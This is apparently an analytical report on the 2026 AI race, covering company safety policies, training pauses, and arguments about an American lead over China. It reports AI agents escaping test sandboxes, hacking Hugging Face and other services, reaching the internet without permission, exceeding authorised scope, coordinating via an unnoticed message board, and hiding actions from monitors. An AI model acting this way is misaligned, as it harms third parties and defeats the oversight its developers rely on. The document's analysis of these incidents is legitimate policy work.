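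This is good evidence that competition weakened some written promises, but much poorer evidence that competition with China did. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 concern "other AI developers", and OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer", without singling out Chinese companies. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), OpenAI's November essay treats competition between companies and between countries as separate subjects. China appears more directly in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants to slow AI development but rejects stopping it, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

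Chinese companies could nevertheless trigger either policy. OpenAI's clause would apply if a Chinese developer released a High-level model with weak safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused requests to build working exploits, although that doesn't show the model had reached OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's policy doesn't define a "significant lead". A seven-month lead over Chinese companies might well count, but a lead of two months or less over OpenAI probably wouldn't. On that reading, competition from American rivals already releases Anthropic from its promise, and Chinese companies would matter mainly if the American companies agreed to slow down together.

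### Whether the market rewards safety

Competition could also make companies more careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield point out that companies have commercial reasons to build safe products. Customers avoid products that fail, courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and a bad reputation is expensive. But they warn that competition can weaken these incentives and lead companies to invest less in safety than they would all prefer.

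Amodei says Anthropic's hiring can contribute to what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

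In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the recruiting effect but thinks it could mislead other companies about what matters to recruits, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values. His larger objection is that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best safety practices in the industry are far from adequate.

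Some safety practices have spread between companies. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first policy. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and the White House Accord then recommended similar steps for the industry. These examples fit Amodei's account, although in the second case the government may have had more influence than recruits or customers. Both practices also cost a company much less than stopping work on a model. In its own policy, Anthropic promises to try to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so.

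Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. It had hoped that other companies would match its responsible practices, but by 2026 it thought it likely enough that rivals would proceed without strong safeguards that it rewrote its policy. Anthropic would have had less reason to drop the pledge if the market had rewarded it enough to make up for falling behind.

Law may be more effective than reputation at making companies keep some of their promises, because a company can't drop a legal duty by publishing a new version of its own policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the new framework applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which still includes measures beyond what the law requires.

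The Hugging Face incident shows when liability and reputation are likely to work. The victim was another company, outsiders could trace the attack to OpenAI, and OpenAI could still be held responsible. It then spent heavily on safeguards it had previously applied only in part. A gradual loss of control might be much harder to trace to one developer, and after human extinction there would be no courts to award damages and no customers to leave. Liability and reputation therefore help prevent a catastrophe only if smaller accidents happen first and companies learn enough from them.

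## The training pauses and delayed releases of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, despite their looser promises, and Meta delayed a launch. No government is known to have ordered any of this. These events are hard to reconcile with the claim that no competitor can risk slowing down, but how much they count against it depends on what stopped, why, and for how long.

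Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Models often run code and use other tools during RL, so a misbehaving model can do damage before its developer releases it.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Its agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied | Runs resumed case by case |
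| OpenAI, August 7 | Its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | About four weeks | Release began on September 3 |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | The hack and Astra's abilities | Some RL training of its latest models | Two weeks | Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Same | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | The run restarted |
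| Anthropic, disclosed August 31 | Followed break-ins by Claude models at three organisations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic kept releasing models |
| Meta, disclosed by September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of its Muse model | "Months" | Meta's AI chief gave no dates |
| OpenAI, September 20 | A research model gained internet access without permission | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days | Training resumed on October 1 |
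| OpenAI, reported September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Its planned October release | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November 19 |
| Anthropic, November 30 | No incident | Start of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Training due to start in January |

### How much work stopped

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause halted only some parts of training, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first so that this work could restart before the rest. The company says the security overhaul brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't published a figure for either.

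According to Forkast, the hold on the largest run was the first time a frontier company had stopped its biggest training effort over safety. It isn't clear how far the run had got, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had "restarted" the run on August 28. Interrupting a run wastes expensive compute unless the company can use it for something else, while postponing one mostly delays the work. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

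Astra came out after a delay of about four weeks, and AFP reported the first rollout on September 3. By then, OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach the Critical level, and it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

The September pause was much broader. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as saying it had stopped "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The pause came 23 days after the large run had restarted under new security requirements. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed RL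 training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

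OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on September 28, and Reuters repeated it the same day. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the models already available on November 19, so OpenAI's customers waited perhaps about a month longer than planned for a new version.

Anthropic's November delay affects pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wants to protect its model weights better and strengthen alignment before pre-training begins. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies and six to 12 months separate American from Chinese models. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead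 over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

Anthropic had once delayed a release for longer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. At that point, Anthropic had no existing product to protect and far less revenue at stake.

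### What competitors did meanwhile

Two of OpenAI's rivals went ahead with new models during its broadest pause. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into the pause, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day before the pause ended. The launches show that a company that pauses alone should expect its competitors to carry on. They aren't evidence that Anthropic and Google sped up to take advantage, because both must have done most of the work before OpenAI stopped.

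The pauses didn't push OpenAI out of the leading group. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though it was three points behind on another index. OpenAI may still be right to complain that the September pause hurt its position, because nobody can observe where it would have been otherwise. Anthropic's own pause in August would have reduced how much ground OpenAI lost to it, whether or not the two companies had agreed to pause.

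Chinese companies don't seem to have gained much either, since their lag seemed to be growing again by late November. A few weeks' delay clearly didn't put China ahead. But chip shortages could explain the growing lag, so it isn't good evidence that American companies can slow down without losing ground.

### The calls to slow down

Before any company announced a pause of this size, employees had asked the industry in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to prepare for a possible slowdown, a weaker request than an immediate one. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes a debate over when a slowdown would be wise and whether it made sense to prepare for one. On July 28 Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI might need to pace development. In August he wrote that he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress", according to SmarterX's *OpenAI Pauses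 Frontier AI Training*.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He had seen little point in a pause when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wants companies to keep training models, but to advance slowly enough to make each one safe and to let outsiders check that they have.

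His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments might have to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's, backed by ways to detect cheating.

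A company can take the first step alone, but having evaluators on site doesn't itself slow development. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they would mainly help companies keep a later agreement. The slowdown would come from the second step. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one possible version, in which a model that reached a set level of capability could go no further until its developer showed that it had particular safety properties. The length of each pause would depend on how hard the evidence was to produce, and a lax standard might cause no delay.

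Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for work on alignment. OpenAI's two training pauses with known lengths total 25 days, about 7% of a year, and covered only part of its work. They were also mainly meant to secure the places where OpenAI trains its models, which is necessary but much easier than making sure a superintelligence has the right aims.

According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match Anthropic's promise on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Altman has kept his pledge at least in part, since Mowshowitz wrote in November about OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators". Neither man promised to slow down by any particular amount.

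Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat reported in September that he implied the industry had no need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's delay of Muse as an example of a company acting on its own. He has since called on every company, including Meta, to use the vast majority of its compute to serve customers instead of letting AI improve itself, according to a post by Alexandr Wang in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). This could slow companies considerably, but if only one company did it, its rivals would have the same chance to get ahead as if it had paused.

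On September 29, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. They are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, although company leaders had praised pacing.

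Amodei went further in his second essay, on November 30, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without limit), and control the pace of the most advanced development. Regulators could block training as well as releases. Anthropic's new delay was partly meant to show that he believed in these principles.

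Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but thinks it falls far short. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. So Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If he is right about how long alignment takes, even a year or two of slowdown would not be enough, and the pauses of 2026 were useful mainly as practice.

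### Wang's essay

The most surprising call for a change of course came from Meta's Wang, who wrote on November 22 that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity's choices over the next year would have great consequences. He thinks the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, and that the remaining work is mostly specialised know-how, experiments and connecting AI to the systems it needs. His main example was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, which an Anthropic mathematician had produced with Claude. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid.

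A mathematical proof is weak support for a claim about every field, because a computer can check each line of a proof, while much research requires slow experiments and judgements that are harder to check. Wang's warning could still be right even if his premise is wrong about timing.

His argument about choice is more relevant to the race. He accuses the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to make it safe. He argues that the whole industry probably has to leave its "default path" for people to keep control. The next day he added that leaders matter more than ever and cited Meta's delay of Muse. So a head of AI at a company in the race is saying openly that the companies have a choice. But he didn't say whether Meta was on the default path, and he announced no new delay. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that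 Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari replied by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### What the companies gave up

Competition does not make slowing down impossible. OpenAI stopped frontier training twice, abandoned a release and was still among the leaders in November. The year's events suggest that a company can slow down for a few weeks if it expects to keep its place. Most of the stoppages followed an incident or an alarming test result. The main exceptions are Anthropic's November delay and perhaps Meta's, for which Wang named no incident.

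No stoppage of known length clearly lasted more than two months, Lifland and Kokotajlo's upper estimate of the gap between the top American companies. The committee in AI 2027 has to decide whether to stop when stopping could mean permanently losing the lead. No company is known to have faced that decision in 2026. Anthropic came closest, but it had just released one of the strongest models available. A company in a weaker position might have started training in November as planned.

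The companies may also have slowed down for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and four other services, and the company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI. Any company in that position would worry about lawsuits. A page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu shows that members of Congress were promoting an AI Kill Switch Act by August. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had told the White House about the Astra delay voluntarily, but a company that expects new rules has a good reason to volunteer such information.

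There were commercial motives too. Anthropic's restricted computing clusters protect its trade secrets as well as the public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, but that at other times pressures outsiders can't easily see force its decisions.

The strong claim fails even given these motives. A company that slows down because it fears a lawsuit has still slowed down in the middle of a race, which suggests that governments could produce longer delays by making it more expensive to rush. But a company that mainly wants to avoid blame will start again once it has fixed the fault it could be blamed for, even if it still doesn't know how to align the model after next.

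It is also hard to tell how much safer the pauses made AI. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would target the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of work, so the two-week pause can't account for much of the improvement. The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it failed to stay within its authorised scope.

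A company can pause in response to an incident only if it notices one. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI trained models for months while they could use what amounted to a shared message board, and it discovered this only after the models had hacked Hugging Face. More careful models could have kept using the board unnoticed, and OpenAI would have had no reason to pause.

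## Anthropic's argument for keeping a lead over China

The pauses of 2026 caused delays of weeks, but a slowdown long enough to solve harder problems would take months or years. An American government considering one would want to know how long it could slow down before China caught up. Anthropic wants to lengthen the American lead. In its May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, it asks Washington to tighten restrictions on China now, so that the United States is well ahead when the most powerful systems arrive.

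### Two versions of 2028

In both scenarios, transformative AI has arrived by 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls. American models are 12–24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the big advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and Chinese companies compete only in a few autocracies. The United States has enough leverage to draw Beijing into cooperating on AI governance and trade.

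In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened its rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts its models to use faster, so it gains an economic and military advantage even though they are slightly weaker. Its military hackers get into infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries using older Chinese chips, which China can spare because it uses American ones at home.

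Anthropic thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as the year when America could have broken away. Its reason for urgency is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors. A country with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner, which makes its compute go further. The paper has three requests:

- **Chips.** Spend more on stopping smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking tools.
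- **Copying.** Make clear in law that large-scale distillation of American models is illegal, and help companies share information about it with one another and the government.
- **Exports.** Promote American AI hardware and models abroad.

The US government's November rule on overseas compute meets part of the first request. The government had earlier moved to loosen restrictions on direct sales. When it prepared to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Amodei compared the decision to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

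### Where the argument comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much the same case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Amodei took it up in January 2025 in an article with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), and developed it over the following weeks. It has three premises and a conclusion:

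1. Advanced AI will bring great military power.
2. It would be dangerous for an authoritarian state to gain that power first.
3. A close race is the most dangerous condition for safety, because neither side dares to stop.
4. Democracies should therefore widen their lead and spend part of it on caution.

An agreement with China might achieve the same caution with fewer drawbacks, but neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei expected much from one. Aschenbrenner thought either side could gain too much by breaking it. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that agreements might make things 10% safer, and that only very strong evidence of danger would persuade two rival powers to do more.

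### How a lead becomes military power

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what better technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose equipment he considers 20–30 years more advanced, destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal at least 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, about the same gap as in 1991. He thinks such a lead could even let a country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

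Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* focuses on who will have enough chips. In January 2025, he estimated that building AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China couldn't get that many, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might be able to make their lead last. If China could get them, he thought it might pull ahead militarily even with AI no better than America's, because it has a larger industrial base and could direct more talent and money to its armed forces.

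Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei hasn't shown how a better model would lead to military domination. A drone needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers as well as software. One country could have the best mathematical model while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. Bauschard would look for a specific gap that changes what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or recover from. He would also ask whether the gap would last beyond the next model release.

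Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to meeting that test. According to Anthropic, it helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to find and exploit those flaws without building any new factories. But America's lead of about seven months has so far produced nothing like the Gulf War. The military premise therefore depends on a takeoff, because a lead that short could be decisive only if AI progress sped up enormously.

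Bauschard also points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes it will obey Beijing. Both dangers can be real, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. But if alignment is very hard, a Chinese government that rushed to superintelligence would lose control of it and could not use it to dominate other countries. If alignment is easy, China could dominate, but there is less need to use a lead for caution. The case for both keeping a lead and using it for caution is strongest for someone who is unsure how hard alignment is.

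### Why it matters who leads

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. Anthropic worries that AI will remove this limit. Aschenbrenner describes robot police and soldiers programmed to obey one leader, which would make coups and uprisings impossible and could make a dictatorship permanent.

A permanent dictatorship would leave some humans in control of the future, so it is not a catastrophe in the sense of the warning. But someone who considers it nearly as bad as extinction might accept a higher risk of extinction to prevent it. This helps explain how people who take the dangers of AI seriously can also want to win the race.

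An American president or company with the same power might also abuse it. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know which values are right, but he prefers democracies because they can correct their mistakes. He concedes that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power to crush opposition, and he can only hope that America's constitutional limits hold. His premise is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to want a lead so large that nobody could restrain the leader.

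### The lead as a safety reserve

The third premise fits the race models, in which a front-runner with a longer lead can take more safety precautions. Amodei said in his ChinaTalk interview that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its AI safe and still be in front. He preferred export controls to faster American development because they widen the gap without using up the time needed for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of two years instead of two months "could easily make all the difference".

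The same arithmetic applies to a smaller lead. If America is seven months ahead and halts for three, it is still four months ahead, provided that China can't copy the work and American companies actually halt. The table shows why both conditions matter. The one-month loss in the second row is invented.

| What happens during the three months | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| China continues at its own pace | 4 months |
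| China loses a month because it has fewer new American models to copy | 5 months |
| China steals America's best unreleased model | Close to zero |
| American companies carry on, and so does China | 7 months, with no time gained for safety |

ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new ones to copy, so the balance might not change much. Theft of an unreleased model is much worse for the leader, because it can erase the whole lead at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight. He cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that the leading companies aren't on track to keep out a determined government. They would therefore have to use part of any slowdown to improve security.

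Parrack thinks a lead in compute is a better reserve than a lead in time. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could match its counterpart's speed with a little under a third of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This would let America slow down for longer without falling behind, but only while the export controls hold.

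The second condition is that the leader stops. No American company can use the national lead to stop on its own, because its domestic rivals are too close behind, though Amodei noted in 2025 that one law could bind them all. Anthropic's paper explains how to build the lead but not how to use it for a pause. None of its three requests would make an American company slow down, and in its good scenario the lead is still growing.

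In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing AI development. According to Bauschard, he accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. A seven-month lead wouldn't cover the extra year or two he wants for alignment. A lead of 12–24 months would, but a slowdown of that length could use up all of it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". A government with that view could accept every measure to lengthen the lead without ever using the extra time to slow down.

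### What safety rules would cost

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 that the safety rules then under discussion would use up 1–2% of the lead. His estimate, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, covers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers.

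Alexander started with the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test models, which he estimated at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He allowed $25 million for a company such as OpenAI to do similar work itself. He thought training GPT-6 would probably cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested raising the estimate tenfold, to 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

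Alexander also assumed that America had ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2% more, America can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten. He thinks the tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the extra cost shortens America's lead by three to six days.

Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules passed. Together they might double the cost of training and cut the advantage to fivefold. By the same conversion, the lead would shrink by about four to seven months, enough to matter in a close race. But selling chips to China could shrink it more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling,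 10 times as much with it, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed advanced chips to be sold to China. He finds it hard to take seriously people who oppose safety rules because of China but support those sales.

Alexander's estimate is a good answer to the claim that testing and disclosure would lose the race, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would have little effect on the lead. A rule that delayed training by three months would shorten the lead by about three months, even if it added little to the budget. The legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 is this kind of rule, since it would control the pace of development. Alexander argues that some safety measures could lengthen the lead, because rules on protecting model weights also keep out Chinese spies.

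### What the winner would do next

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), grants that America would probably reach AGI a year or two before China. China would then see that AGI was possible, declare an emergency and start catching up. America could use its AGI to sabotage Chinese projects, seek approval for air strikes on them, share the technology to placate China, or enjoy fast economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options, and without them America's win would be temporary. The United States was in a similar position after 1945, because building the atomic bomb first had made the Soviet Union want one too.

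Aschenbrenner proposes that once China can see it will lose, the United States should offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In exchange, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. The plan's weakness is that China would have to trust a country strong enough to break the deal without consequences.

Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line, in which an early lead grows because it attracts allies, talent and customers. This answers Gwern if leads do grow this way. But a lead grows only while the leader keeps advancing, and a leader that stops to work on safety gives up some of that growth, so Anthropic can't count the same months both as time for caution and as the start of a permanent advantage.

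### Whether restrictions provoke the race

Critics of export controls, such as the Cairo Review, say the controls encourage China to race and to build its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, noted that by April China had bought none of the advanced chips Washington had newly allowed, apparently because it preferred to build up its own suppliers even if that meant shortages. This supports Anthropic's reply, since allowing chip sales doesn't seem to have weakened China's wish to make its own.

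But China could want its own chips without wanting to build superintelligence first, and Lohn is among those who warn against assuming that it shares America's fixation on having the most advanced models. American pressure could still push it into that race. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it is running out of time to act, which would make a wide lead dangerous in a different way from a narrow one.

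### Anthropic's interests and the case for exports

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Chip controls and a ban on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and export promotion would bring it customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written before Anthropic went public, Karpf (2026) observes that the company was calling for restraint while it was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to sell shares, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept everyone in their current positions would suit Anthropic. Unlike Nvidia, it also has no chips to sell to China, so controls on those sales cost it little.

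Anthropic has given up some business for its position. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told the Senate that in September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned from China, wherever they are based, and that no other frontier company had done so (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Neither the lost business nor Anthropic's stake in the outcome settles whether its argument is right, but that stake is a reason to rely more on figures from people with less to gain or lose, such as CAISI's measurements of the lead.

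Others who want America to win put less weight on restrictions. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that the contest will depend largely on which country innovates and spreads its AI around the world fastest. Chinese open-weight models have an advantage in spreading. Lohn mentions companies that run them on their own servers to avoid sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Chip controls do not make American models more attractive to these companies.

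The two views overlap, since Anthropic also wants to promote exports. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends enforcing the controls more strongly while investing in American AI projects overseas and forming partnerships with countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The two views differ over chips for China and for data centres that run Chinese AI. Chhabra wants American chips abroad to run American models, so that exports don't help Chinese companies fill their own shortages.

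The difference between the two views matters for safety. If American companies had most of the world's AI customers but Chinese models were only a month behind, an American company that found a dangerous fault would have only a month to fix it before China caught up.

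## The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

Anthropic wants a long American lead because it expects the most powerful AI to bring enormous military power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from a similar expectation but argues that if superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other state, a race to build it is likely to go badly even for the winner.

The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from the case for racing and work out what else follows from them. They don't try to show when superintelligence will arrive or how likely it is to escape control.

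One assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage (Katzke and Futerman call it a decisive military advantage) and could dominate even states with nuclear weapons. Winning the race would be worth much less without that advantage. The other assumption is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. If they don't, there may be no rival to race against.

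### Three dangers for the winner

The first danger is war. Nuclear-armed states can deter an invasion by threatening to destroy some of the invader's cities. If superintelligence could take that ability away, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards they could no longer threaten to retaliate. A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a government might gamble on a limited strike on data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war.

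They see only three ways for a racing state to avoid this risk. Its rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the rival isn't racing and there is no need to hurry. The racing state might hide its project, but it would struggle to conceal the data centres, the electricity they use and the disappearance of researchers recruited to work there. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can win, which means the race is close and the leader has no spare time for safety.

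The possibility of theft also weakens the case for racing. America gains little by racing if China can steal the work, but China has more reason to attack if it can't. This argument is a little too simple, because China might hold off if it expected an attack to fail or to bring terrible retaliation. Still, it supports Bauschard's warning that a very long lead could be dangerous too.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of its owner. To give its owner a decisive advantage, the system would also have to be far ahead of other countries' AI. Katzke and Futerman think such a lead would probably require an extremely rapid jump in ability, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research. A jump that fast would also make the system harder to control, because developers would have very little time to check whether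 their methods of control still worked.

This is the most original part of their argument, but it doesn't show that losing control is likely. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept all of it and still put the risk at 1%.

The last danger is a coup at home. The few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too, which would make a coup much easier. In a race, they would also have built the system quickly and in secret, with little public scrutiny. A coup falls outside the warning's definition of catastrophe, but it still counts against racing, because the usual reason for wanting America to win is to protect democracy.

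### Higher risks, smaller gains and neglected alternatives

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more broadly in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that the winner would gain less than those supporters hope, and that there are better alternatives. They appeal only to national self-interest, so a government could accept their case without caring what happens to anyone else.

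The risks they list include takeover by a misaligned AI and a war started to stop a rival from getting AGI first. They also include a small group using obedient AI to seize power, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI because anyone who refused to rely on it would fall behind. Solving alignment would remove only the risk of a misaligned takeover. The others also require laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build however capable the AI is.

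Supporters of racing often reply that alignment research needs advanced models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down would slow alignment too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one. OpenAI did stop in 2026 after its agents misbehaved, but only for days or weeks.

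They summarise their argument in a table of payoffs. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. A state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the higher risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because of the smaller gains.

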